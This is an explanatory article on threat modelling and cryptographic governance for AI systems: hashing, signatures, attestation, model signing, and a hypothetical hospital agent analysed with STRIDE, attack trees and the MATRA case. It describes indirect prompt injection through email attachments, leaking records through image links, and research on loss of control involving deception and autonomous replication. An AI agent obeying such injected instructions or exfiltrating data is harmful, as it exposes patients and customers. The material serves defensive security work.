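# Threat models and cryptographic governance for AI systems, and their limits

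## What a threat model is, and what cryptography can govern

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, against whom, and under which assumptions. Security engineers need one because no defence works against every threat. A lock that stops a burglar, for example, won't stop a landlord with a spare key. In an AI system, the things worth protecting include the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds), the data it learned from, and the instructions it runs under. AI agents, which are AI systems that also act through tools such as e-mail, payments or code execution, need their actions protected too.

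Cryptographic governance means using cryptography to enforce or check rules about models, data and agents. For example, cryptography can let a regulator check that a cloud company runs only the approved model, rather than rely on the company's promise. The check's value depends on the threat model behind it, since a signature that exposes tampering by outsiders won't expose tampering by an insider who holds the signing key.

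### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets, meaning whatever the defender would mind losing. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, sorts them under the classical headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its training data, such as patient records. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that the attacker chose, and an attack on availability keeps users from getting meaningful outputs. These attacks can target any stage from data collection through the model to whatever acts on its output.

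*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the adversary, the party a defence must withstand, by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err. A malware author, for instance, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as benign, and gains nothing if it classifies a benign program as malicious. A threat model has to limit the adversary's capabilities, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights defeats any defence that only inspects inputs. For images, the usual limit is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, which means that the altered image x′ may differ from the original x by at most ε under some measure of distance D, so that, for example, no pixel changes by more than ε.

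On the attacker's knowledge, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a security claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Suppose a company calls its image classifier "robust". If every kind of manipulation counts, a critic can refute the claim by overwriting the model's weights. But if the company can dismiss each successful attack as a kind it never meant to cover, no experiment can refute it. The company could instead claim that the classifier withstands all changes to an image up to a distance of 1.5 under a particular measure. A single successful attack within that limit would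 refute this claim. An attack outside the limit would not, though it may still teach people something useful about the system.

A claim about security can be testable without covering the attacks that occur in practice. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely limit themselves to small changes in pixels, but defend the restriction by arguing that a model that fails this easy test will almost certainly fail harder ones. They also show why ordinary testing cannot replace testing against an adversary. A system that fails on one input in a billion will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time, but an adversary will search for that input.

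A threat model also needs trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives a compact example. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals, and an auditor wants to know that it used the declared model and scoring rubric. Bicakci lists six threats:

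- applicants who write for the model's quirks rather than for merit;
- applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata;
- insiders who change scores afterwards;
- a wrong or substituted model or rubric;
- a submission that someone has filtered before the model reads it;
- a cloud operator who reads the weights or the rubric.

Bicakci's trust boundary encloses a protected region of the processor, where the model runs. The software that parses and cleans each proposal runs outside that region, so the system logs one hash (a short fingerprint) of the original file and another of the cleaned text for an auditor to compare. His design is meant to address the last five threats. He relies mainly on a policy of keeping the model and rubric confidential to counter the first.

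The remaining part of a threat model is its assumptions, including what the defender chooses not to defend against. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests on a model inside protected hardware, assumes an adversary who can intercept, alter and forge messages between components. It excludes denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding. This is a stated exclusion, a threat that the threat model names and declares out of scope. An unstated omission is a threat that the threat model neither covers nor mentions. For example, a document might list every way to tamper with a signed model file but never mention theft of the signing key. Omissions are harder for readers to evaluate than stated exclusions because readers have to discover them first.

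### The other sense of the term

AI safety researchers also use "threat model" to mean an account of how an AI could come to cause harm. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits such an account into a development model, which describes how people arrive at a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team sort the published accounts by technical cause and by path to disaster. The cause may be feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour during training, or a goal that looks right on the training data but turns out wrong elsewhere. The path may involve one system that seeks power, or many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

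AI companies use the term in much the same way, but put more weight on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modelling as a practice borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts map the pathways by which a model could lead to severe harm, for example by helping a group with little skill build a known chemical weapon. The threat scenarios in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are based on similar exercises and cover chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

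One attack within the stated limits is enough to refute a security claim. An account of how people might lose control of AI can't be refuted by a single experiment, so researchers have to weigh the evidence for its parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes eight properties from such accounts, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and grades 19 studies that tested for them. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out newer systems now in use.

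The two senses overlap when a designer treats the AI itself as the adversary and writes down its goals, knowledge and capabilities. Bicakci instead lists threats from applicants, insiders, operators and misconfiguration, and treats the model only as something to protect.

### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography uses threat models in the security sense. It can establish four kinds of fact: where something came from (origin), that nobody has changed it (integrity), that outsiders cannot read it (secrecy), and that a computation followed its stated steps (correct computation).

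A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in a chatbot's standing instructions (its system prompt) produces a completely different hash. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulated system for agents from different organisations, a monitor hashes an agent's system prompt just before the agent runs and blocks it if the hash differs from the approved value. Some inputs must share a hash, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. A match is therefore strong evidence of integrity, as long as the attacker could not also replace the approved value.

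To build a Merkle tree for a large collection, one hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. Someone who holds the root of a dataset with about a million records (2²⁰) can confirm that a given record belongs to it using only 20 further hashes and none of the other records. For models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a flatter structure, a list of hashes with one for each file or portion of a very large file. An optional root hash serves as the model's single identifier. A user who needs only some of the files can then check only those.

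A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes some data so that a later change is detectable. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say it should be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different data. A developer could publish a commitment to its training set in January and show the set to a regulator in June, and the regulator could confirm that the set hadn't changed. This wouldn't prove that the developer trained on that set. A bare hash binds well but hides badly when the data is easy to guess. For example, anyone can uncover a hashed "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing the results. Practical schemes mix in a random value to prevent this.

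Unlike these tools, a digital signature establishes origin. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the data and that it is unchanged. Balan and colleagues explain that a signature scheme is usually considered secure if an adversary who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. CoSAI proposes that model producers sign statements about a model's digest, its properties (such as a test score), and its provenance, which is the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. A false statement can still carry a valid signature. CoSAI says users should respond by trusting a signer less after catching it in a falsehood, but this helps only once someone has discovered the falsehood.

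A public key is a long number, and a certificate ties it to a name. An authority that the checker already trusts signs a statement that the key belongs to, say, a particular hospital. Software can hold certificates too. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard under which an issuing service examines a running process before giving it a short-lived certificate. The certificate shows that the process at the other end of a connection is trusted, but it doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

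Keeping data secret during computation requires hardware protection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's operator. Intel, AMD and ARM offer versions. The processor encrypts the memory, so a grant agency could run its confidential rubric on a rented server without showing it to the cloud company. The protection fails if the isolation is broken, and published attacks have sometimes broken it.

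Attestation lets someone check remotely what such hardware is running. The checker sends a fresh random value, called a nonce. The processor returns a signed report containing the nonce and a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration the TEE loaded at launch. In Bicakci's account, the checker confirms that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement matches an approved one, and that the nonce is the one just sent, which rules out an old report.

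*KNOX* (2026), a hardware sandbox for generative models, specifies what a checker may conclude from each of its attestations and which values the signature covers. This is good practice because the conclusion is easy to overstate. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out, the checker still has to trust the hardware vendor and whoever verifies the report. A report on how a machine started up gives no information about the model unless the deployment also measures the model file, which not every deployment does. Sources also use the word "attestation" differently. CoSAI uses it for any signed claim about a model, while *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* uses it for comparisons within a single program, with no signed report.

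A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without this reliance on hardware, and reveals nothing else about the computation's secret inputs. An honest prover can convince an honest checker of a true statement, and nobody can convince the checker of a false one, though in most practical systems this holds only against provers with realistic computing power. A company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from the model it had committed to, and not from a cheaper one, while keeping the weights secret. Bicakci considers the computation required prohibitive for routine use with models that have tens of billions of parameters. A replay check, in which someone runs a recorded computation again to see whether the result matches, requires less computation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes replay checks for agents, with a declared tolerance because language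 models do not always produce exactly the same output.

None of these tools establishes that a model behaves well. If a producer signs a model that has a hidden flaw, the signature still verifies, the hash matches and the hardware correctly reports that the approved file is running. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signed test score comes closest, but it is only as informative as the test. Good behavior is even harder to establish for agents, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. Otsuka and colleagues therefore argue that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

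### Three questions that cryptography can help to answer

To control which models run on its systems, an organisation writes down whose signatures it accepts and which models it allows, and a program checks each model against those rules before loading it. In CoSAI's scheme, the program first checks the signer's identity, then recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, then applies any further rules, such as a ban on a risky file format. Someone could tamper with the files after a check at download, so CoSAI recommends another check immediately before use.

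*Is this the approved data?* These tools compare a dataset, or a single input, with a version that someone has vouched for. C2PA, the standards group behind signed provenance records for photographs and video, extends those records to datasets and models in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, so that tampering can be detected. Harmless changes are detected too, and Balan and colleagues note that even cropping a photograph invalidates the camera's original signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software. A dataset can also match its approved hash and still contain many errors that the approver missed.

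To control what an agent may do, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting it plan freely but giving it no power to carry out high-risk actions on its own. Before a prescription takes effect, for example, separate authorities must each sign off on a precondition, and a fixed policy then decides. A medical register might confirm the doctor's licence, and a laboratory might confirm a test result. The policy is applied by a rule checker, a deterministic program separate from the AI that tests each command against signed rules before the command takes effect. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that each action come with a proof that it satisfies the policy, so the checker doesn't have to trust the agent or repeat its computation, though someone must still write the policy correctly.

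Permission to take an action also does not imply permission for all its consequences. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, ask which tools an agent should have, which data it may process, and whether the combination stays within its assigned task. They worry that an agent can take a series of individually authorised steps and reach a result that nobody approved. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer database and to send e-mail. If each command is checked separately, both steps could pass even though the agent is e-mailing the customer list to someone outside the company.

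## How a threat model for an AI system is built

Security engineers often build a threat model by answering four questions: what the team is building, how it might fail or come under attack, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine attributes these questions to the Threat Modeling Manifesto.

A hypothetical hospital runs a language model on servers rented from a cloud company. The hospital has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on letters about its patients so that it can draft new letters in the same style. The model also drives an agent that reads incoming e-mail, looks up letters and replies. The hospital wants to know how the letters could leak and how much of that risk cryptography can remove.

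### What are we working on?

Engineers usually start with a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs in a system, the places where it stores data, the people and outside systems it deals with, and the paths data takes between them. In the hospital, a program combines an e-mail from outside with the agent's standing instructions and any relevant letters into a single prompt. The model processes the prompt, and the agent's tools carry out the resulting commands, such as searching the archive or sending a reply. The diagram also shows the letter archive, the model file, the logs, and the cloud company's staff, who have access to the machines.

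Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends modelling the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify it. If a developer gave the agent a calendar tool last month, the diagram should include it even if no document mentions it.

The next step is to list the assets. The letters are the obvious one, but the model file is another, partly because models can memorise training data, so a thief who takes the file may also get fragments of letters. Microsoft adds less tangible assets, such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and warns that teams often under-protect them. It also suggests writing down what the system should never do. The hospital might decide that the agent must never send a patient's letter to an address it doesn't recognise.

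The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. Two are easy to find in the hospital's diagram: the point where e-mail enters from the internet, and the line between the hospital and the cloud company. A third is specific to AI. Ordinary software treats an incoming message as data, but a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and may follow an instruction that a stranger put in an e-mail. This is called prompt injection, and it is "indirect" when the instruction reaches the model through material such as a web page or an attachment. Microsoft therefore treats the program that assembles the prompt as a separate security boundary.

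Training data needs a boundary too. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), an early guide from Microsoft, advises engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and whoever supplied it. It describes a company that collects oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can change what the company's model learns without access to the company's own systems. The hospital's letters come from its own archive, which is safer, but some of them probably quote referrals written elsewhere. For such cases, the guide suggests that engineers ask how they would know if someone had tampered with their data.

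For larger systems, the MAESTRO framework splits the diagram into layers, such as infrastructure, models, agents and plugins. The Infosecurity Magazine article recommends it for answering the first question. The layers help show who can attack where. The cloud company's staff work at the infrastructure layer, while someone who e-mails the agent needs no access to it. The layers also help settle who is responsible for what. A 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the security of shared AI data centres among the operator, the tenant and the owner of the model, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The hospital is a tenant and also owns at least the fine-tuned version of the model, so it can't leave all of the security to the operator.

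### What can go wrong?

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Analysts go through the data-flow diagram and consider which kinds apply to each element. They usually consider all six for a running program, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a path between programs.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, give each category a version for AI. The table sets their versions beside threats to the hospital.

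| STRIDE category | What the attacker does | Version in STRIDE-AI | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Imitates a trusted model service to collect prompts | A fake model server collects the letters that clinicians submit |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | Poisons the training data or the model | Someone alters old letters so that the model learns to leave out allergies |
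| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later prove | Destroys the record that links an output to its source | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can tell which e-mail triggered a reply |
| Information disclosure | Reads what should be secret | Recovers training data by querying the model | Repeated questions draw out a sentence from a real letter |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Sends inputs that use up computing power | Very long e-mails keep the model busy all morning |
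| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that they should not have | Gets around the model's safety training | A stranger's e-mail makes the agent search the archive on the stranger's behalf |

The AI versions work better as additions to the originals than as replacements, because some of them are narrower. For example, an agent that e-mails a letter to a stranger has disclosed information, even though nobody recovered any training data. Similarly, in the last row, the stranger can gain access to the archive through the agent without breaching the model's safety training, because looking up a letter is a normal request.

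Private information can be inferred even when no document leaks. Marshall and colleagues cite research that inferred the main procedure a patient had undergone from attributes such as age, gender and hospital. They class this as a privacy issue rather than a security issue, but include it because the two overlap. A hospital should likewise include such inferences in its threat model.

STRIDE won't help an analyst think of prompt injection if they have never heard of it, so analysts also consult catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker does it). MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes the September 2025 edition, which had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. That edition also introduced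 a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies has since helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, with wider coverage of agents, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. ATLAS doesn't replace catalogues of ordinary attacks, which the hospital still needs because someone could, for example, steal a server administrator's password. ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalogue, covers threats of this kind. Its October 2026 edition lists 227 techniques for attacking organisations' ordinary computer systems (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

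OWASP, a community best known for its list of web security risks, also publishes a list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The other seven categories are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the databases that models search, and improper handling of outputs.

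All ten categories were already in the 2025 edition, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight of them changed rank. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the list, says the experts' ranking matched the incident data most clearly on excessive agency. This is useful evidence for the hospital, whose agent can read letters and send e-mail. A separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers agents in more detail, including attacks that hijack an agent's goal.

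NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is a reference work that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft uses "SI" where readers may expect "AI". According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence".

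A catalogue entry such as "prompt injection" is too general to act on, so analysts restate it for their own system. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi et al., 2026) uses a sentence pattern that names the actor, the actor's access, the action, its impact and the consequence. For the hospital, one such sentence would be "A person who can e-mail the agent can hide an instruction in an attachment, which leads the agent to send letters to an outside address, resulting in the exposure of medical records." Analysts can then check each part, such as whether the agent opens attachments and whether it can write to outside addresses.

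### How capable is the adversary?

A control that stops a bored teenager may not stop an intelligence service, so a threat model should say how capable an attacker it has in mind. The best-known scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. It grades attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, in five tiers:

- amateurs, comparable to one person with several days and up to $1,000;
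- professionals looking for easy targets, comparable to one person with several weeks and up to $10,000;
- criminal syndicates and insiders, comparable to ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million;
- standard operations by leading state cyber organisations, comparable to a hundred people with a year and up to $10 million;
- the top-priority operations of the most capable states, comparable to a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion.

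RAND then defines five security levels, one for each tier of attacker. A developer at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third tier from stealing its weights.

The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a looser approach. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a "security goal" that states which threat actors their security measures should withstand. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, and take account of what the company's models can do now and may do later. The chapter is meant for developers of the most capable models, so it wouldn't bind the hospital. But the hospital could write a similar goal, such as withstanding criminals and dishonest cloud staff but not a foreign intelligence service.

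These tiers measure the effort behind an attempt to steal weights, so a high security level doesn't protect against every weaker attacker. The hospital could guard its model file well enough to stop a criminal syndicate and still lose letters to one person who writes a clever e-mail. That person needs little money or skill, because the hospital has given the agent access to the letters.

### An attack tree for leaked letters

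An attack tree shows how the threats are related. The root is the harm, and the branches below it are the ways to cause it. An attacker needs only one of the steps joined by OR, but all of the steps joined by AND.

Suppose the hospital draws a tree for "letters leak" over one year. All of the figures below are invented.

- **Injected instruction AND sending tool.** Someone e-mails the agent an instruction that it follows (0.3), and the agent has a sending tool that carries letters out (0.5).
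- **OR operator reads memory.** Someone at the cloud company reads letters from the server's memory while the model is running (0.02).
- **OR swapped model file AND no signature check.** Someone replaces the model file with one containing code that copies letters out (0.05), and nobody checks the file's signature before loading it (0.8).

If the steps are independent, the probabilities within a branch multiply. The first branch comes to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the last to 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The letters stay safe only if every branch fails, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (0.85 × 0.98 × 0.96), or about 20%.

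Cryptography could close the last two branches. The hospital could run the model in a trusted execution environment, the isolated part of a processor described earlier, and check by attestation that the isolation is on. It could also refuse to load any model file without a valid signature. If both measures worked perfectly, only the first branch would remain, and the chance of a leak would be 15%. If the hospital only removed the sending tool, the chance would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 6%.

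| What the hospital does | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Isolates the model and checks signatures | 15% |
| Removes the sending tool | 6% |
| Limits the tool to approved addresses | 7% |
| Limits the tool, isolates the model and checks signatures | 1.5% |

The last two rows replace the 0.5 with 0.05, also an invented figure, to show the effect of a list of approved addresses. The list still lets the agent write to other hospitals, whereas blocking all sending would make it much less useful. The cryptographic measures also become relatively more valuable, because they now address most of the remaining risk.

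In such a calculation, the comparison between controls can be more reliable than the total. Removing the tool beats the two cryptographic measures as long as the chance of a successful injection is above roughly 12%. To make that choice, the hospital only needs to know that the chance is well above 12%, not whether it is 30% or 60%.

The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is often false. An attacker might inject instructions only into agents that can send e-mail, which could raise the probability of the first branch from 0.15 to as much as 0.3. Without this assumption, the same figures are compatible with any total between 2% and 37%. The total also leaves out any branches that nobody thought to include in the tree.

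### What are we going to do about it?

Most organisations cannot address every threat at once, so they commonly rank threats by multiplying likelihood by impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each factor from 1 to 5 and call a product of 20 or more critical. A likely attack (4) with catastrophic results (5) scores 20, so it would be among the first threats to address.

Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for systems at massive scale, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. It recommends using impact to choose which threats to deal with first, and likelihood to choose how to deal with them. Rare but severe failures might go to a human reviewer, for example, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

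Part of this problem comes from measuring likelihood per interaction. If the hospital's agent handles 1,000 e-mails a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once every three years. Counting expected failures per year shows the difference in scale, but this only works for accidents, because an attacker who finds the rare input can send it every day.

Once the hospital has ranked its threats, it can reduce a risk, accept it, or remove the feature that causes it. Microsoft recommends controls that limit the damage when a model misreads an instruction, such as giving the agent only the access it needs (least privilege), keeping lists of approved destinations, and asking a person to approve actions that can't be undone. The Infosecurity Magazine article also mentions AIDEFEND, a collection of defences against the attacks in catalogues such as ATLAS.

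### MATRA: a published case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) does a similar exercise for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In its scenario, a developer who runs an online booking service uses OpenClaw to answer customers' e-mails, run commands on his computer and query the service's live database. He gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The scenario follows OpenClaw's documented features and default settings, but the scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements from attacks.

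The threat model starts with a data-flow diagram and lists seven assets, including the database, the developer's passwords and keys, and the agent's long-term memory. For each asset, it considers how a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would affect the business. This produces nine harmful outcomes, eight of which it rates as high impact. It then includes only the threat sources with a credible motive and a way in: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accident.

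MATRA grades likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high instead of using probabilities, and combines the two grades into a risk score from 1 to 9. When an attack needs two things to succeed, such as manipulating the model and getting data out, MATRA takes the easiest method for each and uses the lower of the two likelihoods. In the hospital's first branch, this would give a more cautious figure of 0.3 rather than 0.15. However, Van hamme and colleagues concede that the rule may underestimate risk because it doesn't account for how several moderate risks add up. To compensate, they also look at the full set of workable attacks.

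In the main example, a customer sends a support e-mail with hidden instructions in an attachment, perhaps written in invisible characters. The agent reads it, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. With the default settings, the risk score is 9, the maximum.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that in this case has no network access, prevents the agent from sending records with an ordinary command. The score stays at 9, however, because the e-mail tool runs outside the sandbox and the agent can still e-mail the records. It can also put them in the address of an image in a Telegram message. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which delivers the records to whoever controls that address. The score falls to 3 only with a list of approved e-mail recipients and a filter that cleans suspicious links from the agent's messages. Even then, the researchers rate a successful injection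 as highly likely, because the agent's job is to read customers' e-mail.

Another example has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid" and cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. The researchers score this 6 by default, and 3 if the agent can read the database but not change it.

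| Harm | Default score | With a sandbox | With a targeted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer extracts other customers' records | 9 | 9 | 3, with approved recipients and cleaned messages |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | No help | 3, with read-only access |
| A competitor overloads the database | 9 | No help | 3, with limits on queries |

The sandbox doesn't help in the last two cases because the agent needs to reach the database to do its work. Least privilege does better, but read-only access that stops the agent from cancelling the wrong bookings also stops it from cancelling the right ones. As an alternative, the researchers suggest letting the agent prepare a change and having a person confirm it.

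A high-impact harm also can't score below 3 on MATRA's scale, however unlikely it becomes, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that the threat has gone away.

None of the controls that lowered these scores was cryptographic, partly because OpenClaw runs on the developer's own computer and the four threat sources don't include a cloud operator or anyone who might swap a model file. The hospital has to worry about both, so it has more use for attestation and signatures. But it also has the e-mail problem, and in both MATRA's estimates for that problem and the invented figures above, the largest reductions come from limiting what the agent can do.

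### Did we do a good enough job?

One way to test whether controls work is to attack the system before and after adding them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did this with a chatbot that answered questions about an invented company's products and read customers' e-mails. They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped formatting from incoming documents and clearly marked the e-mails as untrusted text, the success rate fell to 15%.

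The hospital could replace its invented 0.3 with a measurement from a test like this. But Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested one small model in a sandbox, and 50 prompts can't show how the chatbot would fare against an attacker who studied the new defence and wrote prompts to get around it. The risk also grows if attackers can try again. At a 15% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 80%.

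Reviewers should also check the threat model itself. Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built a system that drafts threat models automatically from a program's source code. Across seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored its threat statements, attack trees and proposed defences between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but accepted only 29% of the links between attack steps and catalogue entries. The researchers attribute this to the component that matches text to the catalogue, since a single request to the same language model without that component scored 63%. Users of such a tool should therefore check the catalogue references especially carefully, because a wrong reference can lead to the wrong defence.

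The last piece is a register of the assumptions that must hold for the controls to work. For each one, the hospital can record what would happen if the assumption were false and how anyone would notice.

| Assumption | If it fails | How the hospital might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The processor keeps the cloud company's staff out of the model's memory | Staff can read letters again | The manufacturer or a researcher announces a flaw |
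| Nobody has stolen the key that signs model files | A swapped file passes the signature check | The signing log shows a signature that nobody can explain |
| The agent can send data only through its e-mail tool | An injected instruction finds another way out | Testers try other routes, such as image links |
| Nobody altered the letters before fine-tuning | The model has learned from false records | The letters no longer match the hashes recorded earlier |

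Exclusions belong in the register too. Leo and colleagues state that their tool analyses a system's design, and that detecting and responding to attacks while the system runs is out of scope. The hospital might exclude the threat of a doctor photographing a letter on a screen, since neither a signature nor a list of approved addresses would prevent that.

The hospital can also use the register to tell when to reopen the threat model. If a developer lets the agent post to a messaging app, for example, the third assumption is no longer true, and the 7% in the earlier table no longer applies. ATLAS now changes every month, so the hospital should also note which edition it used and check later ones for attacks missing from its tree.

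## Signing models and datasets

In the hospital's attack tree, someone could swap the model file because nobody checked its signature before loading it. Reading the file wouldn't reveal the swap. Google (2025) argues for signing because users can't inspect the weights and so need another way to find out where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

A common format for doing this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, which works on the security of open-source software. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers the whole model, however many files it has. The process has five steps:

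1. The developer's software hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces that the model can process).
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature.

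If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest, its signature no longer verifies, and making a new valid signature requires the private key.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

OMS lets signers choose which kind of key to use. A company can use a key pair or certificates it already has, but then it must keep the private key safe for as long as people trust the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys.

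Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models. The developer, or the software that trains the model, logs in through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, and the developer publishes the model with proof that the log contains them. The certificate expires before most people download the model, but the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

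Users must also specify whose signature they expect. IBM, which signs its Granite models through Sigstore, tells users to check for a particular IBM e-mail address and for IBM's login service. Without these checks, a fake Granite model that an attacker signed under another identity would pass verification.

The log can't stop a rogue employee from signing a bad model in the company's name, but it records the signature, so the company can find it if someone is checking the log. In a post to the oss-security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) doesn't consider Sigstore's dependence on a central log a major problem, because Sigstore's design also relies on outside parties, called monitors and witnesses, to watch the log.

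### Who signs, and who checks

Signing used to be rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Only 132 of them, or 0.21%, had signed changes.

Some large vendors now sign their models routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM still calls its signing feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. The prototype uses the author's Kaggle account as the identity, so authors don't have to do anything extra. But if an attacker took over an account, the prototype would also sign the models they uploaded.

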